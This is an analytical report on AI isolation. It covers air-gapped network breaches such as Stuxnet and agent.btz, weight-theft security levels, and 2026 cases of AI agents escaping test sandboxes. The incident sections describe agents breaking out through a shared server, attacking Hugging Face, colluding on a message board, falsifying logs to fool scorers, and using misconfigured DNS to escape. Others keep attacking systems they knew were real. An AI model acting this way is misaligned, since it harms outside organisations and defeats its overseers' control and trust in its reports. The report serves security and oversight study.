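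Disconnecting a robot also does little to protect people from its owner, who can order it to do harm, and the maker can no longer intervene remotely. An offline humanoid is therefore safe only from distant attackers. Only physical limits on the robot's body are useful against a nearby attacker, a faulty model or a malicious owner.

### Limits on the body and their costs

**Speed and force caps** reduce the harm from a collision. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), so at a walking speed of one metre per second it has a kinetic energy of ½ × 41 × 1² ≈ 20 joules. At half that speed it has about 5 joules, but takes twice as long to cross a room. A force cap also limits what the robot can lift. With 50 newtons of upward force at its hands, it can hold about 5 kilograms (50 ÷ 9.8), so a full ten-litre watering can would be too heavy.

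However, a speed cap does not prevent the robot from falling on someone. If its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases 41 × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 200 joules, ten times the robot's energy when walking. The software that a cap restrains must also be unable to change it. Laflamme's findings suggest that an attacker who controls the G1's main computer could switch off its safety checks. Google DeepMind recommends separate low-level controllers for force and balance, together with safety mechanisms in the hardware. A cap built into the motors is hardest to remove, but the owner can't raise it for one heavy job either.

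**A fenced workspace** keeps the robot away from people and from other computers, cables and drives. It is probably the strongest single limit, provided that the robot can't reach the latch or climb over. The fence takes up floor space, and work has to pause whenever someone enters. In a fenced workspace, a fixed arm is usually simpler than a humanoid and does not fall over.

**A wired stop switch** cuts the power without depending on the robot's software. This works well for a fixed arm, but a two-legged robot that loses power collapses, possibly onto the person who pressed the switch. Delaying the power cut by a few seconds would let the robot kneel first, but it would depend on its software during the delay. A robot that kept walking at one metre per second instead of kneeling could travel three metres in three seconds. The cable also limits the robot's range and can trip people. A button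 on the robot's back needs no cable, but someone has to get close enough to press it.

A wireless stop button would be more convenient, but it needs a radio. One compromise is a separate receiver that connects only to the power circuit and cuts the power when it loses a steady signal. An attacker could then stop the robot but could not steer it or extract data. Ordinary radio interference would also stop the robot occasionally, and each stop could make it fall.

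**Removing the radios** closes the route that both Bluetooth attacks used. Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to use isolated Wi-Fi and disable Bluetooth, but told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", because owners have no ordinary way to secure it. Removing the hardware is safer than changing a setting, which an attacker might change back. But the owner has to open the robot to do it, and then handle setup, updates and troubleshooting through a cable. The cable sockets become the obvious way in, and one of Laflamme's two attacks already worked over a wired connection.

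A factory can combine all four limits fairly cheaply. Its robot repeats a few tasks in one place, staff are nearby, and a fence and a cable are ordinary equipment. In a home, a fence is impractical and a cable is a nuisance. Removing the radios would also cut off the remote operator the family may depend on when the robot gets stuck. That leaves speed and force caps and a button on the robot's body, which someone who has fallen may be unable to reach.

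## The record of air-gapped networks

Armies, intelligence agencies and industrial plants kept their most sensitive computers off the internet long before anyone needed to isolate an AI system. Their networks are the longest-running test of physical isolation, but they are mainly evidence of how well isolation keeps outsiders out, since ordinary software doesn't try to leave.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it was built to damage industrial equipment. Its likely target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which ran thousands of centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond explain in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Engineers program such systems from ordinary Windows computers. The security company Symantec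 notes in its February 2011 analysis of the worm that these computers are often disconnected even from a plant's internal network.

Somebody therefore had to carry the worm in. Its makers released it at five organisations with a presence in Iran, where Symantec's researchers identified ten initial infections that occurred between June 2009 and May 2010. Three came from one USB drive that somebody plugged into three computers on the same day. The researchers think the worm then spread through local networks and crossed to the isolated machines on a removable drive, although they call this scenario speculation.

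Albright and colleagues suggest that Natanz staff may have unknowingly carried Stuxnet in. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant reported that a recruited engineer had taken it in. SecurityWeek quotes Ralph Langner, who had analysed the worm in depth, disputing one detail of that story: "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Nobody has settled the exact route, but every account involves a person.

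An attacker on the internet can't control a program on the far side of an air gap, so Stuxnet's makers built everything needed for the sabotage into the worm. They also gave it a way to update. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, a study of an early version, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report that a newer copy brought in on a USB drive could pass the new version to other infected machines on the isolated network. The early version closed valves around the centrifuges while replaying recordings of normal sensor readings to the operators. Later versions changed the centrifuges' speed.

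The evidence of damage is circumstantial. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Up to 10% of this model break each year, which would mean about 220 failures in three months, well below the number replaced. The speeds programmed into the worm also match the model closely. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers the worm looked for, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same period. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges.

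The first Stuxnet infection that Symantec could date took place on 23 June 2009, 359 days before a security firm first reported the worm on 17 June 2010. An earlier version went unnoticed for longer, even though someone had submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, more than two and a half years before the report.

The air gap made the attack expensive. Symantec's researchers estimate that it may have required five to ten core developers working for about six months, plus support staff and a replica of the target's equipment for testing. Most attackers could not afford this, but a government can, and it might well consider the weights of a leading AI model worth the price.

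### The 2008 breach of classified US networks

Agent.btz, the worm that entered the US military's classified networks in 2008, was much cruder. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that it infected one network that carries secret material and another that carries top-secret intelligence to US officials around the world, and describes such networks as typically air-gapped. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) says both had "only the thinnest of connections to the public internet", which makes them cases of strict network isolation under this report's definitions.

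The worm copied itself from USB drives to computers and back. Most infections were in Afghanistan, and officials thought someone there had probably used a drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never found the one that started it.

In October 2008 an analyst at the National Security Agency noticed that the worm was sending signals intended for its maker from inside the classified network. Nobody could tell how long it had been there. The same worm had appeared on the military computers of another NATO government four months earlier.

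The isolation failed to keep the worm out, but it may well have prevented the worm from sending out secrets. Officials told Nakashima that they found no evidence that it had reached its controller or delivered any documents. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn sounded more alarmed in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), where he blamed a foreign intelligence agency and described the infection as a "digital beachhead". Some of the troops who cleaned it up doubted this, partly because Symantec had rated the worm's family as a very low risk in 2007. If they were right, the case is more worrying for defenders, because an unremarkable worm got into top-secret systems that nobody had targeted.

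The clean-up took nearly 14 months. The general in charge of network defence asked how many computers the military had and could not get an answer for over a month. Confidence in the isolation was part of the trouble. "We did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," Lynn said later, in remarks reproduced by CHDS, a US homeland security centre.

The Pentagon banned USB drives in November 2008 and kept the ban until February 2010. Officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. They needed the drives partly because the networks were separate, so isolation had led to the file transfers that let the worm in. An isolated AI system requires the same kind of transfer whenever it needs new documents, software or weights.

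### What malware for air-gapped networks has in common

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 sets of malicious programs then publicly known to have been built to communicate across an air gap. Four of them had come to light in the first half of 2020. All used USB drives to carry data across the gap and were made for espionage, although at least one could also sabotage equipment. ESET had no samples of three of them, which are known only from leaked documents.

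Most of these programs have two parts. The first infects an internet-connected computer, waits for someone to plug in a USB drive, and copies the second part onto it. When the drive is plugged into the isolated machine, the second part infects that machine and collects files. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the first part sends the files to the attacker. In rarer cases, the attack uses no connected computer, and someone on site appears to have prepared the drive and collected it afterwards.

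About half of the 17 could only send data out, so the attacker could not send them new commands. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands, such as stealing files of a certain type. The air gap therefore limited what attackers could do even after they had crossed it.

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that a compromised computer can signal slowly across an air gap by sound, light or radio. ESET found no confirmed attack that used such signals, although there had been alleged sightings. Drives suit an attacker better because they hold far more data, can carry malware in as well as files out, and are already taken past the guards by staff. A covert signal needs a receiver close by, and the attacker must first get software onto the isolated machine, which usually requires a drive.

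A site can protect itself against the known methods fairly cheaply. If it brings in documents through a data diode and never lets a used drive leave, stolen files have no ordinary way out. A collaborator could still smuggle out a drive. A diode also would not have stopped Stuxnet, which could work without sending anything back.

Isolation makes a machine harder to reach but also harder to update, which tends to leave it with older, weaker software. More than three quarters of the 17 relied on Windows features or flaws that let a program on a USB drive start when someone inserted the drive or opened a folder. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws of this sort in a decade, but an air-gapped computer stays vulnerable until someone brings the fix to it.

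### Missing cases

The count of seventeen attack tools can't be turned into a failure rate. It includes only tools that someone discovered and published, and nobody knows how many air-gapped networks exist or how often attackers have tried to enter them.

Undetected breaches make the record look better than it is. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' machines, and air-gapped machines send none. Several of the programs that ESET reviewed had been active for years before anyone exposed them. More have appeared since. A group called GoldenJackal stole information from air-gapped European government systems on at least three occasions, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

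Malware can take decades to discover. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* describes a program that tampered with the results of high-precision calculations. Attackers used it in 2005, but researchers didn't publish an analysis until 2026. Its targets may not have been air-gapped, but isolation would hardly have made the program easier to find.

The record also omits successful defenses, which makes air gaps look less effective than they are. Spy agencies don't announce when they give up on an air-gapped target, nor do guards when they confiscate an infected drive. The two omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and no one has measured either effect.

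The record may also be missing attacks by sound, light or radio. Investigators often start from an infected drive or a connected computer, and an attack that used neither after the initial infection would leave them less to find. Defenders with limited money should still start with the drives.

### AI systems on isolated networks

Governments now run advanced AI models on networks of this kind. In May 2024, after 18 months of work, Microsoft announced a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies that ran in a cloud cut off from the internet. It could answer questions, write code and read files that analysts gave it, but could not search the web. The service started about 14 months after GPT-4's public release in March 2023.

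Microsoft also set up the model so that it didn't learn from the files it read. If its weights changed with use, it could retain a secret from one analyst and reveal it to another who wasn't cleared to see it. The restriction protects secrets from uncleared users inside the isolated network, which the air gap can't do, but it also prevents the model from improving with use.

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its o-series models, which reason through a problem before answering, on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists at the three main US nuclear weapons laboratories would share it. The series was only a few months old, so the laboratories could expect a nearly current model. A supercomputer site also loses less by going offline than most offices do, because the simulations and experimental data its scientists need are already on site.

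In 2025, Google began selling its Gemini models for air-gapped servers that customers keep in their own buildings. The servers need no connection to Google, which suits governments and companies with strict rules on where their data may go. The models can summarise, translate and search a customer's own documents, but they cannot use Google's live web search.

These customers can get closed models, so they avoid the lag of several months that comes with open-weight ones. They are still delayed by security approval, installation and testing, and staff have to repeat much of that work for every new version they carry in. A site that still ran the original GPT-4 in October 2026 would be using a model more than three and a half years old.

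In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the US Defense Department's classified networks. The company said the models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, with safety checks that OpenAI operates. This lets OpenAI keep some oversight that it would lose if it handed over the weights. But a classified cloud serves many offices, so it is more like the networks that agent.btz infected than like a single server in a locked room. One infected drive at any of those offices could bring malware into the network.

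### RAND's security levels

The weights of an AI model are valuable enough to attract the kind of attacker that built Stuxnet. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND published a report on how developers could protect weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 ways to attack and judged which attackers could carry out each one. They then set five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

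| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime group or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A capable state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
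| 5 | A leading state on one of its top priorities | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Stuxnet probably belongs at level 4 or 5. SecurityWeek repeats a claim that it cost $1 billion to $2 billion, but two well-known security researchers doubted the amount.

An air gap matters most at the fifth level. For training and research, Nevo and colleagues recommend completely isolated networks. For models in use, they recommend physical limits on how fast data can leave and special hardware that runs the model without exposing its weights. They expected a developer would need help from national security agencies to reach this level. SecurityWeek reports that they concluded current methods probably can't secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

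At the fifth level, a company would have to pay for equipment and guards, and its researchers would have to work inside the isolated site, the problem Adler raised about moving teams to the data centres. They could no longer install new software packages whenever they wanted. A limit on outgoing data also restricts how many customers the company can serve.

Suppose the limit is 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second. A token averages about four characters, or 32 bits as ordinary text, so the link carries about 31,000 tokens a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, the site can serve about 600 people at once:

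1,000,000 ÷ 32 ÷ 50 = 625.

That would be enough for a research institute or a government department, but not for a public chatbot. It would also be too little for video, which can take several megabits per second for a single viewer. A company that earns money from millions of users would have to keep its best model off the market or protect it less strictly.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It lists 44 ways to attack these insights and again defines five levels. Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. An air gap does little to stop an engineer from taking them to a new job. A developer that isolates its weights perfectly could still lose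 its lead to a competitor that learned how to train a similar model.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Weights are easier to guard because there are so many of them. A model with 1 trillion weights at 1 byte each takes up 1 trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the link:

- At 1 megabit per second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.
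- At 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Defenders would have three months to notice a theft over the slower link, but only a couple of hours over the faster one. The limit has to apply to all the site's links combined, since a hundred links at 1 megabit per second would carry the whole model out in about 22 hours. A thief could also halve all these times by compressing the weights to 4 bits each, though the model would lose some quality.

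Three months is short compared with the cases above. Stuxnet was active for 359 days before anyone reported it, long enough to copy this model almost four times at 1 megabit per second. So a speed limit helps only if somebody also checks what is leaving. At a site that should send out a few megabytes of text a day, a steady full-speed stream would be easy to spot. If permitted traffic already fills the link, a theft is harder to spot but takes longer, because it has to share the capacity.

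The same arithmetic explains why signals sent by sound, light or radio are a minor threat to weights. At 1,000 bits per second (an invented figure), copying the weights would take about 250 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. A site therefore has to protect small secrets from slow channels even if its weights are safe from them.

A removable drive gets around any limit on the network. A drive that holds 1 trillion bytes fits in a pocket, and at a write speed of 1 gigabit per second it would fill in the same 2.2 hours. The site could disable the ports for these drives, search people at the door and require two employees for every transfer. These measures are slow and unpopular, as the Pentagon found when it banned USB drives, but a network limit is of little use without them.

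### An AI system on the inside

Air-gapped networks have held up best against outsiders, so a laboratory worried mainly about theft has good reason to disconnect its servers. The best-funded states could still attack it, but it would face far fewer attackers than if its servers were online.

Air-gapped networks have a worse record against insiders. Not long after agent.btz, someone copied a massive amount of material from a classified US network and gave it to WikiLeaks. Nakashima notes that the government accused an Army intelligence analyst. The new defences against malware did not prevent the leak, because an analyst already has permission to use the network.

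These cases are much less informative about an AI system that is itself the danger. In each, a person outside the network decided to attack and prepared the software in advance. None of the isolated machines held a program that could study its surroundings, look for new weaknesses and talk to the staff. Until recently, air-gapped networks held nothing that might try to escape, so the lack of known escapes is no evidence that such a system would stay contained.

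Stuxnet, the closest comparison, worked on an isolated network without outside instructions, spread to other machines and showed the operators false readings. An AI system that controlled equipment in an air-gapped factory could do similar harm without crossing the gap. But Stuxnet's makers had plans of the target and probably a replica to practise on. An AI system inside would have to discover the layout itself, unless its operators had given it the manuals for its job.

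Harmful output from an AI system could also be harder to detect. Analysts found agent.btz because it kept trying to contact outside computers from a network where such attempts were suspicious. An AI system produces a lot of legitimate output, so a report that staff had asked for could contain a hidden harmful message. The operators will copy its reports onto a drive themselves, whereas spies had to get their software onto a drive without anyone noticing.

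## Incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

During tests in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute took unauthorised actions against real people and computers. These incidents are better evidence of whether isolation holds against an AI system than cases of malware entering air-gapped networks, because the agents started inside their test environments.

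The cases in the table all come from cybersecurity tests. Before releasing a model, a developer switches off some of its usual safeguards and gives it targets to break into, to learn what the model could do if someone misused it. In these incidents, the agents attacked things other than the targets they were given.

| Case | Boundary meant to hold | General kind of failure | Harm to outsiders | Time to detection | Air gap? |
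|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Sandboxes with no direct internet access | Unknown flaws in a shared server that could reach the internet | Break-in to one company's live systems; use of four accounts on other services | 11 days, after missed warnings | No |
| Three Anthropic incidents, from April | A test network that Anthropic believed was offline | Misconfiguration | Break-ins at three organisations | Up to about three months | No |
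| A fourth Anthropic incident, January | The same | Misconfiguration | Access to real outside systems | About six months or more | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | None, because the internet was open on purpose | Agents went beyond the test's scope | Failed attempts against real people and organisations; no known damage | Up to three days | No |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and submit a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

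According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. But many tasks needed extra software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes download packages from a shared internal server that could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the server's software and reached the internet through it. They also used the server to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

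In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

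The agents divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but produce information for the rest.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected login details and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator control of one of its research clusters.

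Press reports differ on how many other services the agents reached. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered only one, the cloud provider Modal, where a customer had left a program open for anyone on the internet to run code in. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents got into four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. Hugging Face was the only company whose platform they broke into. Agents in other evaluations had accessed a few more accounts elsewhere.

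Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, 11 days after OpenAI's agents had reached the internet, OpenAI received the alert that led it to them. It connected them to the attack the next day.

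Eleven days is a generous figure, because OpenAI had three earlier chances to stop the agents.

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access during training. The managers who handled the later alerts did not know what this meant.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue.
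- **5 July.** The agents' traffic had crashed the package server. Responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it, rebuilt it and closed the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

The monitoring produced usable warnings, but people then decided to continue. OpenAI now has another model read its agents' written reasoning, and says this system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI tuned the system after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

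Faster alerts also help only if someone acts on them. In August OpenAI said it now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is working on tools that would stop a test automatically when nobody responds.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs.

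Each task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a flag. According to its instructions, Anthropic's model Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because Anthropic and its partner Irregular had misunderstood each other. Irregular specialises in security, so even experts can make this kind of mistake.

In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target and attacked the real site in four runs. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three incidents. In every run, the model's reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but the model continued the attack.

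In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers download from. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's network. Early on, the model had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

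In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's online application. It later worked out that the target was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped without prompting.

Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but is rightly cautious about inferring a trend from three different tasks. The slow detection is harder to excuse. The earliest incident happened in April, but nobody noticed it until Anthropic searched its records in late July and found all three incidents in a day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

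*Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems* reports a similar case from January that the company missed in its earlier search. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into real systems from an outside partner's misconfigured sandbox, and it had again been told it was offline.

### Tests with the internet open on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in its tests, but only to help them attack targets inside a test range. The agents therefore did not have to breach a boundary to reach outside systems. AISI reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).

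Seven models took part. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two in a single run. Agents contacted real people with malicious files, planted hidden instructions for other companies' AI coding systems, and left behind accounts that later agents could use. In the clearest case, Mythos 5 kept up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person, although nobody had specifically told it to.

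GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were milder. According to OpenAI, the model registered accounts with outside providers and exposed a server holding attack code to the internet. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. AISI still counted both actions as unsanctioned because they used real outside services and the task did not require them.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known resulting harm. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

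AISI's runs show how often agents misused a connection that had been left open, which gives a rough idea of what isolation is meant to prevent. The 8% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 (about 1 in 23,500) to estimate how much safer a nominally offline test is, because AISI counted every unsanctioned action and Anthropic counted only break-ins. Many of Anthropic's runs also probably had no open connection to misuse.

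### What the agents were trying to do

A model's motive for an action can only mean the purpose stated in its written reasoning. Current models usually write out this reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it.

OpenAI first explained the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the answers to ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already had a way to produce the flags without solving their tasks, but they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's own version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

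This resembles the program Babcock and colleagues imagined, which breaks out of Super Mario Brothers to get a higher score. Neither account describes hostility to people or a wish for freedom. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

The agents' reasoning shows that many recognised they were doing something forbidden. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help other agents, which OpenAI had encouraged by training its models to collaborate.

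Impossible tasks seem to have led agents to look for a way out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked on a task for longer were also more likely to end up on the board.

Isolation can make tasks impossible too. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that its sandbox blocked. It reasoned at length, then attacked the package server to try to reach them. According to OpenAI's technical report, models probed their surroundings most when internet access or other expected tools were missing. Some of this probing worked and earned a reward, so training made it more common. A developer who cuts the connection should therefore remove the tasks that depend on it, or reward an agent for reporting that a task cannot be done.

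Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That is a fair description of the runs in which Claude mistook real computers for part of the exercise. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in two of its four runs the model recognised that the system was real, which gave it good reason to stop, and then decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It is unclear whether the description fits AISI's runs, because the institute is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that its targets were real people.

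### The limits of what companies disclose

Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose tests went wrong. They hold the records, and they decide what to look for and what to publish.

Wijk and colleagues had more access than outsiders usually get, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR took no payment. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company limited them to seven questions. The investigation did not cover the training that produced the behaviour, the safeguards that failed, or events after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they point out.

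The investigators could not question the research model behind most of the attack. They also could not read all the material themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but doubt they would have noticed if it had. They also suspect it described the other agents too charitably.

The records may not be fully reliable. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained entries falsified by agents, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's report says that none of the falsification attempts the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements may concern different logs or different periods, but neither document reconciles them.

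Companies also choose which incidents to announce. In May, OpenAI agents made about 15,000 edits to a German wiki, using it as a message board for getting around restrictions. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers found the edits by searching the internet. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI already knew about the episode but confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. There have probably been other incidents that are not publicly known.

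Anthropic has agreed to a broader outside review by METR. Anthropic's alignment assessment of the incidents says that METR will have eight weeks, with a possible extension, and access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred. Employees may also share confidential information with the investigators.

### Whether isolation failed

No system in these cases was behind an air gap, so the cases do not show that isolation in general fails against capable AI systems.

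OpenAI ran the agents in a cluster with managed outside links, the third step on the ladder of isolation. Software rules separated the agents from the internet, but one server was connected to both. The sandbox needed that exception to be useful, and the agents could get out by breaking it alone rather than every layer of protection. This failure is strong evidence against the arrangement.

Of the cases in the table, only OpenAI's involved a system breaking through a barrier that was actually in place. In Anthropic's cases, the boundary on Claude existed only in the instructions, so these cases are evidence about people more than about whether barriers hold. AISI's agents had permission to be online.

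An air gap would almost certainly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, as long as staff carried software packages in by hand and kept the package server off the internet too. The agents could have taken over that server completely and still found no link to the outside. They also could not have created one, because software alone cannot plug in a cable. On a connected cluster, a program that takes over the right software can change the network boundary. In July, agents with administrator control set up new entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's cluster to the internet.

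This argument rests on how air gaps work, and nobody has tested it on agents like these. Staff and drives would still have moved in and out of an air-gapped site, and Stuxnet probably reached its target by that kind of route. The ExploitGym agents had no reason to try such a route while an easier one was available, so we can learn little from their behaviour about whether they could use it.

Operators would also have to check before a test starts that air-gapped machines are actually disconnected. Anthropic mistakenly believed that its test machines were offline, and an operator could make the same mistake about a site with a forgotten cable or an active wireless card. Checking for hardware is simpler than checking every rule in a network's software.

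Much of what went wrong at OpenAI would also have happened behind an air gap. The agents did not need internet access to find one another, take over the package server or falsify entries in their own transcripts. Babcock and colleagues' 2016 requirements for truthful logs and separate tests cover two of these failures.

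## Training frontier models offline

After these incidents, two of the leading AI developers restricted their models' internet access. Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations on 9 October 2026, although InfoCom describes the step more narrowly, as a start on limiting what Anthropic's newest models could reach. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it was training its frontier models and running most of its evaluations without live internet access.

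This is the closest thing so far to a large field trial of isolation. But OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and changed how it trains models to behave during the same months, so if its agents now cause no problems, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to isolation. Most of the published detail also comes from OpenAI itself.

### How OpenAI's arrangement works

OpenAI's models power agents such as Dots, which browse websites and use apps for customers, so the models' training has to include browsing. Much of this browsing takes place during reinforcement learning, the stage in which models are scored on tasks.

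Suppose one task is to find a museum's opening hours. The model writes a command to open the museum's web page, and four layers determine what happens next.

1. A sandbox runs the model's browser and code with restricted privileges.
2. The sandbox runs inside a lightweight virtual machine, which is there to hold any code that gets out of the sandbox.
3. A perimeter around the whole cluster blocks traffic to the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* adds that identity checks, traffic filters and internal divisions separate parts of the network from each other.
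4. The offline world supplies a stored copy of the page. The model gets something to read, and the museum's own server never receives a request.

The model can exchange messages only with agents that OpenAI has authorised it to contact. Monitoring software should stop the run if it detects dangerous activity.

In July, the agents had needed to take over only one shared server to reach the internet. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that breaking into one workload or supporting service should not be enough, by itself, to reach the internet or another internal network. An agent should now need to exploit several flaws in a row. As an illustration, if three layers each stopped 99 of 100 attempts and failed independently, one attempt in a million would get through. Real layers don't fail independently, because an agent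 skilled enough to break the first is more likely than average to break the second.

This arrangement keeps some outside connections, so it is not an air gap. The connections are used for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Researchers use metrics to see whether a run is learning and logs to reconstruct what happened, while authentication establishes who is logging in.

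Long before this, OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called "airgap" an underspecified term that downplayed the compromises needed for "inherently connected systems like AI services". The post favoured flexible network isolation that lets a system work offline, which is roughly what the company has now built.

### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI's offline training environment had already failed to isolate a model once before the company announced it. On 20 September, a research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and the model tried and failed to reach ordinary search engines. It then found a misconfigured DNS service (DNS looks up the addresses of websites) and used it to question a public chatbot.

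The monitoring software detected the incident within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model.

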